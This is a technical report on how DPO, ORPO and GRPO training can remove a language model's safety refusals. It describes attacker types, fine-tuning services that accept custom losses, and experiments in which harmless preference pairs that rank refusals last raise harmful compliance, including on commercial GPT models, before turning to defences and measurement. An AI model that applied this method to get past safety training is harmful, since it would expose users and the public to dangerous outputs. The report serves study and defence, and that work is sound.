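# How preference-optimisation losses can be turned against a model's safety, and how to defend the loss

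## Preference training, and who can misuse it

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or a judge model marks one response in each pair as better, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Developers use this method to make chat models more helpful and to make them decline harmful requests. But someone who marks the harmful response as better, and changes nothing else, trains the model to comply with requests it used to decline. Training that has this effect on a safety-trained model is called harmful fine-tuning.

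### How a model learns to refuse

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and generates text by sampling one token at a time. Pretraining sets these probabilities using an enormous body of text. The model then has wide knowledge, some of it dangerous, and no consistent tendency to withhold any of it. Developers add that tendency through safety training, in which they pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model until a refusal is the likely response.

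Dangerous knowledge mostly stays in a model's weights after safety training, so an attacker has little to teach the model. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has the resources to fine-tune a model but not to repeat its whole post-training, and who wants to unlock and strengthen what the model can already do.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to install refusals, and also the simplest way to remove them. It raises the probability of given target responses by driving down the loss

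$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole response. No term here singles out a bad response and pushes it down. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed what follows from that. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in a public dialogue dataset and tracked the dispreferred ones as well. Both became more likely together, and the dispreferred responses sometimes ended up ahead. Training had moved the model towards dialogue in general, good and bad.

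Comparisons supply the missing contrast. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into something a model can optimise, most methods assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the scores govern how often people choose one response over the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives that probability as

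$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and when the difference is large, the higher-scoring one is almost certain to be chosen. In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

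A reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. A language model that chases its scores without limit can drift into ungrammatical or repetitive output that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model at the start of this training stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

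### The DPO, ORPO and GRPO losses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward; $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for real text, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model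 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the preference pairs. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times how much the preferred response has gained on the dispreferred one in log-probability, relative to the reference model. Each DPO update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

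Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model too. Hong and colleagues wanted one training stage in place of two, so they kept the SFT loss and added a mild penalty on the dispreferred response. In the compact form that *RainbowPO* (2024) gives,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

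Here $p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so long answers are not penalised for their length. The odds of a response are $p/(1-p)$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the preference term, which Hong and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. Both terms of the ORPO loss raise the probability of the preferred response, but only the $\lambda$ term lowers the probability of the dispreferred one.

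Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning, and it needs no prepared answers. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and a reward model or a program gives each a score $r_i$. The response's advantage is its score measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

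Training then maximises the objective that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced (the loss is its negative):

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{mean}_i\,\text{mean}_t\; s_{i,t}\big], \qquad s_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The objective averages $s_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to move further in one update. GRPO raises the probability of every token in responses that scored above their group's average and lowers it for every token in responses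 that scored below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage measures only a response's value relative to others for the same prompt. If all responses in a group earn the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

### Where the direction comes from

None of these formulas contains a term for harm. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in DPO flips the sign of the margin. At the first step, when the model still equals its reference, the margin is zero and the weight is one half under either labelling, so swapping the labels exactly negates the update. In ORPO, the swap also makes the SFT term train the model on the response that was originally rejected. For GRPO, suppose a model gives four responses to a harmful prompt, two of which are refusals, and the scorer gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The mean and standard deviation are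 both 0.5, so refusals get an advantage of +1 and compliant answers get −1. If the scorer instead gives 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, the signs reverse.

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO and GRPO in a single form, as a sum over tokens of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, each multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1. For the other methods, the labels or the reward determine its sign, apart from a small contribution from GRPO's drift penalty. The meaning of a response affects the gradient only through those labels or that reward.

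*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same DPO and ORPO losses to remove safety from four open models and to restore it. The objective differed only in which response was labelled as preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which does not study attacks, tested a clipped reinforcement-learning loss that gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every dispreferred one −1. Using only the sign of the label and no learned reward, it performed as well as DPO on every model tested except the largest, at 30 billion parameters. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) concludes that the process that produces and judges the training data determines the direction of alignment, and that the algorithm alone does not.

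The penalty for drifting from the reference model is the part of the loss that comes closest to a safeguard. The reference model is normally safe when an attack begins, and a high $\beta$ heavily penalises moving away from it. But the penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, good or bad, so it would also slow the repair of a damaged model. It protects only if someone other than the attacker sets $\beta$, and ORPO has no such term. The preference labels determine which responses training favours, but not all of its side effects, since even pairs with nothing harmful in them can lower refusals.

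### Three attackers

What an attacker can do with these losses depends on which parts of the training run the attacker controls.

A **data contributor** controls some of the preference pairs in someone else's training run. Developers do let outsiders supply this data. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new ones. Many labels also now come from other models acting as judges. The contributor can plant false labels but cannot choose the loss, the reference model, $\beta$ or the rest of the data.

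A **service customer** pays a provider to fine-tune the provider's copy of a model. Feng and colleagues treat this as black-box access because the customer submits the training data and settings but never sees the weights. The customer can submit a dataset made up entirely of harmful pairs. Some services also let the customer write the reward, and some let the customer write the loss.

A **weight holder**, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, controls everything, including whether any safety measure in the training code runs. Replacing the loss takes little effort. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, shows users how to substitute their own preference loss. Weight holders can also share the altered model. Zhang and colleagues worry about such models reappearing on open platforms, where a company may download one and have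 to make it safe again before using it.

Defences can be sorted by whether the defender still controls the loss when the attack happens. An objective-level defence changes the training loss or the reward, rather than filtering data or outputs. Against a data contributor, the developer still controls the loss and can choose one that tolerates wrong labels. A weight holder trains the model without the developer's involvement, so the developer must rely on hardening, which is extra training before release meant to make later harmful fine-tuning fail or ruin the model. Service customers fall between these two cases, and how much control the developer keeps depends on the service.

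| Attacker | Attacker chooses | Who sets the loss during the attack | Objective-level options left to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some preference pairs | Developer | A loss that tolerates false labels |
| Service customer, fixed loss | All pairs, sometimes $\beta$ | Provider | Extra safety terms in the loss |
| Service customer, own reward | Prompts and scoring rule | Provider, except for the reward | Extra terms, or a second reward |
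| Service customer, own loss | Data and loss | Customer | Changes to the update itself; hardening beforehand |
| Weight holder | Everything | Attacker | Hardening before release |

### What fine-tuning services allow in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the best-known preference-training service with a fixed loss. Under its *Direct preference optimization* guide, customers upload prompts, each with a preferred and a non-preferred output, and can set beta from 0 to 2, with lower values making the model follow the new preferences more aggressively. They cannot change the loss. OpenAI closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

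OpenAI also offered a service in which customers supply the reward. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer defines a grader that gives each response a numerical score, and the platform samples several responses per prompt and updates the model's weights to favour high-scoring ones. The guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model. The *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, leaving the service with no supported model after that date.

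Microsoft still offers much the same methods. For the classic portal of its Foundry platform, it lists DPO for GPT-4o and three GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, and it recommends DPO for improving safety, among other things. In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability. It supports only SFT for the open-weight models in Foundry's list, such as Llama-3.3-70B. Feng and colleagues name Amazon Bedrock as another provider of reinforcement fine-tuning.

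Other companies rent out training infrastructure and let customers choose the loss. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, has built-in losses for SFT and reinforcement learning. Customers can also pass in any differentiable loss, according to the company's *Loss Functions* guide, which gives DPO as an example. Fireworks AI provides ready recipes for SFT, DPO and ORPO, and supports reinforcement learning with custom rewards and losses. Baseten's *Loss functions* page documents a built-in DPO loss and an option for custom losses.

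Where a custom loss is computed affects which defences a provider can use. At Fireworks AI, the provider's GPUs compute the probability of each token and send these probabilities to the customer. The customer's function turns them into a loss on the customer's own machine, which sends back only the resulting gradients. The provider handles the tokens and gradients but never sees the formula, so it cannot add a safety term to the loss. It still performs the update on its own hardware, and could in principle alter or refuse it. It is unclear how much this would help, because these platforms mostly train open-weight models, and a customer they turned away could often download the same weights. The largest models are a partial exception, since few people have the hardware to train them.

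Providers also have controls outside the loss. After each DPO job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including hate and instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many examples in any one category fail. This check works regardless of how the damage was done, but only if the provider also serves the finished model.

### Measuring harm and remaining capability

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that a judge finds the model to have answered harmfully. For $N$ requests it is

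$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the model's response to request $x_i$ and $J$ equals 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues, who call it the unsafety score, took 1,900 requests from four public benchmarks and removed those that overlapped in meaning with their training data, so that a high score could not come from memorised answers. Three models judged each response and the majority decided. On a sample that people also labelled, the agreement was 0.84. That is good enough to tell a refusing model from a compliant one, though a gap of a few points between two losses deserves little weight, and rates from papers with different judges or test sets are hard to compare at all.

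A judge of this kind records whether the model complied with the request, not whether the answer would work. Feng and colleagues argue that real attackers are seldom satisfied with a model that is uncensored but "intellectually degraded", because complex harmful tasks need intact reasoning and coding. They therefore adapt questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to test whether the model has the expertise to answer as well as the willingness.

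The more general check is whether the model retains its capabilities. Zhang and colleagues measure this by averaging its accuracy on four standard tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). A drop in that average can mislead. Two of their SFT variants lost points partly because the models had become slightly worse at following instructions.

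Attack success rate and capability score can each make a bad result look good when reported alone. A model that training has reduced to gibberish has an attack success rate near zero, and so does one that refuses every request. Gibberish is a failure in a model that serves ordinary customers, although the defender of a hardened model may intend it as the result of an attack. A defender therefore needs to measure capability after adding the defence but before any attack, to see how much the defence reduced it, and again after the attack, to see how capable the attacker's model is. Feng and colleagues also require that honest customers can still train the protected model on harmless tasks, which matters to anyone selling fine-tuning. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, needs its own test because a multiple-choice mathematics exam will not reveal it.

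## How a preference loss can push refusals down

DPO reduces its loss by widening the gap in likelihood between a preferred and a dispreferred response, which it can do by making the preferred one more likely or the dispreferred one less likely. Often most of the widening comes from making the dispreferred one less likely. If that response is a refusal, the model learns to refuse less, and the change can extend to requests outside the training data.

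### The gradient under either labelling

For a single preference pair the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, so the loss changes with the margin at the rate $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, which leaves only two terms of the margin that depend on the parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

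Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes $y_w$ up and $y_l$ down. Now exchange the labels but keep the original names for the two responses. The margin becomes $-m$, and the gradient becomes

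$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}} = +\beta\,\sigma(m)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Swapping the labels flips the sign of the bracketed term but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The weight also differs, except at the first step, as the previous section noted. Whether the loss teaches refusal or removes it therefore depends on the labels.

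Earlier safety training does not weaken the swapped update. Suppose a developer has used DPO to give refusals a margin of 3 over harmful answers. Someone who fine-tunes the finished model will normally use that model as the new reference, so the margin starts at zero and the weight starts at one half. If they used the developer's original reference instead, the swapped margin would start at −3 and the weight at $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$, so the first updates would be stronger.

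Some evidence also suggests that preference training changes very little inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly moved, and those that promote toxic words remained. Training had added a small offset, spread over many layers, that kept the model's internal activity away from those weights. Lee and colleagues could then restore the toxic behaviour. GPT-2 medium is a small model that never learned to refuse anything, so the result is only suggestive for modern chat models. It is consistent, though, with how quickly refusals disappear in the experiments below.

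### Why the refusal moves and the helpful answer does not

The gradient treats the two log-probabilities symmetrically, but a log-probability can never rise above zero and can fall without limit. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the token's log-probability is −0.01, and training can raise it by at most 0.01. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6, which can keep falling indefinitely. The derivatives show the same asymmetry, because a token's log-probability responds to its own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) at a rate of one minus its probability, which is 0.01 for the first token and 0.99 for the second.

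Most tokens in a helpful answer the model wrote itself are like the first. A refusal to a harmless prompt contains at least one token like the second, usually near the start, where the model would have to begin declining.

Several analyses of DPO find that it tends to act more strongly on the dispreferred response than on the preferred one. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the loss's sensitivity to each response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the dispreferred response is ten times less probable than the preferred one, a small change in its probability moves the loss ten times as much, and this effect grows as the response becomes less probable. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) describes the same tendency: when the dispreferred response is already very improbable, DPO quickly lowers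 its probability further and changes that of the preferred response only slightly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the loss is lowest when the dispreferred response has a probability near zero, regardless of the preferred response. These results concern probabilities, but training adjusts parameters that affect many probabilities at once, so the results describe a tendency and cannot predict a particular run.

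An invented example makes the sizes concrete. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and take a harmless prompt with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the dispreferred one. The reference model gives the helpful answer a log-probability of −20 and the refusal −10. (This does not mean that the model usually refuses. The helpful answer is one of a vast number of possible helpful answers, each of them improbable as an exact string.) After training, the values are −19 and −40. The margin is then

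$$m = 0.1 \times \big[(-19 - (-40)) - (-20 - (-10))\big] = 0.1 \times [21 + 10] = 3.1,$$

and the loss has fallen from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to $\log(1 + e^{-3.1}) \approx 0.044$. The gap between the responses has widened by 31 units, of which the helpful answer contributed 1 and the refusal 30.

Other outcomes for the same pair can be compared with this one:

| Helpful answer | Refusal | Margin | Loss |
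|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | −10 (start) | 0 | 0.693 |
| −19 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 0 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| −19 | −40 | 3.1 | 0.044 |
| −25 | −46 | 3.1 | 0.044 |

The third row shows the most that the helpful answer could lower the loss by itself. Even if training made that exact string certain, the loss would stop at 0.127, and only a drop in the refusal's probability could reduce it further. The change per token also depends on length. If the helpful answer has 200 tokens and the refusal has 10, the probability of a typical token rises from about 0.90 to 0.91 in the helpful answer and drops from 0.37 to 0.02 in the refusal. A user would notice that the model had stopped refusing, but would see no difference in how it writes helpful answers.

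The size of $\beta$ determines how far the gap must widen to reach a given loss. For a margin of 3.1, the gap must widen by 31 units of log-probability when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 6.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A low $\beta$ therefore allows more damage before the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks.

### When the preferred response falls as well

In the last row of the table, both responses become less probable, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. DPO has no term that prevents this. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a training run in which the probability of the dispreferred response falls steadily, while that of the preferred response rises slowly at first and then falls too.

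During preference training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities sum to one, some other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, but the paper calls the displacement catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

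The first experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of other words, including "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, and it scores the token by the inner product of that vector with its current internal state. DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. Up to a constant that is the same for every other token, the log-probability of $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

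$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle.$$

Whatever two similar tokens have in common cancels in the subtraction. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so the remaining direction says little about negation and may happen to favour "Yes". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's internal states. If $H_w$ is the sum of those states along the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum along the dispreferred one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

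$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

On subsets of two public preference datasets, higher CHES scores predicted more displacement, meaning a larger drop in the probability of the preferred responses. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more probable. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

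In the result that matters most for safety, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to strengthen refusals and weakened them instead. They took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, had each write two responses per prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, like longer versions of "No" and "Never", and a second model had chosen which one to prefer. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them less likely to refuse at all.

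The drop occurred even though no pairs were mislabelled. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores avoided it and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also stopped the drop, but refusals rose less. (The next section describes how ORPO, which includes such a term, behaves differently from DPO.) Using a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models also worked. A developer who samples both responses from a model that is already fairly safe should therefore expect many pairs in which both responses are refusals, and remove them before training.

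### A customer who only wants fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues weakened refusals while trying to strengthen them. More commonly, a customer wants to weaken some refusals. Safety-trained models decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a business whose users keep meeting such refusals has good reason to train them away. DPO suits this purpose because it can train the model to prefer a useful answer to the refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used DPO this way and found the largest reductions in overrefusal with prompts close to the model's boundary between safe and unsafe.

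Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1 8B to prefer answering over refusing on safe prompts that it had wrongly declined. The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that look risky but are not. On the benchmark's 250 safe prompts, over-refusal fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, or from 22 prompts to 1. But the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, rose from 11.33% to 87.33%.

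Yoon and colleagues measured over-refusal on the same prompt set that supplied the training prompts, so the figure of 0.4% may understate how often the model refuses new harmless requests. The rise in harmful answers is more trustworthy because the training data contained no harmful requests. However, it comes from a single experiment on one model of modest size, and the experiment does not show how much damage a gentler training run would have done.

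The effect is not confined to small open models. Yoon and colleagues also ran DPO through OpenAI's commercial service, using a very small set of harmless preference pairs in which the dispreferred response was again a refusal. They tested the results on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 300 harmful instructions in ten categories. The "before" rates in this table follow from the multiples they report:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | School mathematics, before and after | Instruction following, before and after |
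|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 12% | 59.13% | 86.28 → 92.19 | 91.13 → 82.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 7% | 70.20% | 79.98 → 80.44 | 92.81 → 87.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 10% | 54.80% | 85.29 → 86.35 | 91.25 → 88.73 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 6% | 81.73% | 82.49 → 76.72 | 85.61 → 75.66 |

All four models became less exact at following instructions, and the smallest also got worse at mathematics, but an attacker would still have a capable model. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with one human annotator on 82.3% of a sample of responses and with another on 81.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other on only 76.0%. These judgements are too noisy to rank the four models closely, but noise cannot account for jumps of 45 points or more. On four further benchmarks of harmful requests, this training again did more damage to GPT-4o's safety than any of the four earlier methods that Yoon and colleagues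 compared it with, all of them based on supervised training with harmless data.

### What drives the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety a little whatever the loss. To separate that effect from the effect of pushing refusals down, Yoon and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o run with a dispreferred response that was not a refusal. The attack success rate was 21%, against 59% with refusals. GPT-4o started at about 12%, so the control also raised the rate, but roughly four-fifths of the increase in the run with refusals depended on the dispreferred response being a refusal. The exact wording of the refusal mattered little. This control is the paper's strongest evidence about the cause, though it covers only one model.

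The loss curves from Llama-3.1 8B match the worked example. The SFT loss on the helpful answers stayed low throughout training because the model already assigned them high probability, which left little room for improvement. The SFT loss on the refusals rose steadily as they became less probable. Yoon and colleagues also tracked refusals to harmful requests that were not in the training data, and the loss on those rose in the same way. As the DPO loss fell towards zero, which an engineer would normally take as a sign that training was going well, the attack success rate rose without reversing.

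The third measurement concerns gradients. For a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_A$ of one loss, the change in another loss $\mathcal{L}_B$ with gradient $g_B$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_A, g_B \rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on A also improves B. If they point in opposite directions, training on A makes B worse. Yoon and colleagues computed these similarities over the first ten tokens of each response, where a model usually commits itself to answering or refusing (some defences restrict changes to these tokens, as a later section explains). They compared training on harmless data with the gradients for answering and for refusing harmful requests:

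| Training on harmless data | Similarity to answering harmful requests | Similarity to refusing them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, refusals dispreferred | 0.1580 | −0.1351 |
| Supervised training | 0.0723 | 0.0090 |

The similarity is a cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1. With as many dimensions as a language model has parameters, unrelated directions have a cosine very close to zero, so 0.158 is larger than it looks. The second column shows how the methods differ. Supervised training made harmful answers somewhat more likely and barely affected refusals, whereas DPO pushed directly against refusals. The supervised comparison used one particular earlier attack, and the figures don't measure step length, so they don't give a general ratio between DPO and SFT.

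### Is there one refusal mechanism?

Yoon and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model uses the same mechanism to refuse harmless and harmful prompts, so suppressing it on harmless prompts also suppresses it on harmful ones. Earlier work gives this idea some support. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that, in a range of chat models, removing one direction from the model's internal activity largely disabled refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

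Later studies have complicated this account. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, where the instruction is harmless but the text to be processed sounds dangerous. They computed one direction for correct refusals and another for mistaken ones, each as the average internal activity on refused prompts minus the average on harmless prompts that the model answered. The cosine between the two was only 0.41. Correct refusals shared a direction across inputs, while the direction of mistaken refusals varied with the task. Removing that shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, a larger reduction than for mistaken refusals. An intervention that took the task into account eliminated mistaken refusals and disturbed correct ones less.

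Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied eleven sets of prompts, covering harmful requests, incomplete questions, things the model cannot do, and harmless prompts it refuses by mistake. The refusal directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts of every kind, harmful or harmless. They attribute this to internal features that all types of refusal share, with further features affecting the style and subject of a refusal. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, mistaken refusals of harmless prompts also dropped towards zero, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to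 safety.

These two studies suggest that refusals of harmless and harmful prompts partly share a mechanism. Damage can therefore spread from harmless prompts to harmful ones, though it may still be possible to reduce one kind of refusal without the other. However, both studies intervened on a finished model's activity, and neither trained a model with DPO.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how over-refusal arises, provides supporting evidence from training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful prompts were more similar to the gradients for refusing harmless but risky-sounding prompts than to those for answering those harmless prompts. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also pushed it towards refusing the harmless ones. Because an inner product is the same in either order, the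 formula above implies that reducing refusals of the harmless prompts should also reduce refusals of harmful ones. Yoon and colleagues' customer case looks like an example of this effect in a different model.

But the same paper contains the best evidence that the damage is avoidable. Chen and colleagues trained three models with SFT on a mixture of ordinary requests with answers, risky-sounding harmless requests with answers, and harmful requests with refusals. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, this plain mixture raised compliance on a hard benchmark of harmless prompts from 20% to 59%. The safety score went from 96% to 97% on one set of harmful requests and stayed at 99.81% on another. Their method, GOAL, removes the part of the harmless-prompt updates that lies along the main directions of the harmful-prompt gradients, and trains the model to keep the two kinds of prompt apart internally. GOAL raised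 compliance on the same benchmark to 73%, with the same safety scores as the plain mixture. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also reduced over-refusal while keeping strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). It did this by choosing harmless training examples that resemble the phrases that set off refusals.

These results may mean that refusals come from overlapping mechanisms, and that a model keeps its refusals of harmful requests when training reinforces them. A single indivisible mechanism would make the results hard to explain. Every pair in Yoon and colleagues' data ranked an answer above a refusal, so none taught the model to refuse a harmful request. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the damage caused by the shared mechanism from the damage caused by the lack of pairs favouring refusal. Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot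 separate the two either, because they used SFT, which never explicitly pushes a refusal down, and because safety had already survived training on the plain mixture before GOAL removed anything.

The attack success rates count against a simpler explanation, that training merely made certain stock refusal phrases unlikely. A model that had lost only its usual apology could still have declined in other words, but these models gave harmful answers. No study in this group includes the decisive experiment, which would identify the shared features, hold them fixed while DPO lowers refusals on harmless prompts, and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The shared mechanism is the most plausible explanation, but it remains unproved.

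### Testing the model after training

A provider can act on the results without first establishing the mechanism. Training data that are harmless in every line can still produce an unsafe model, so the provider has to test how the model behaves after training and not rely only on inspecting the data.

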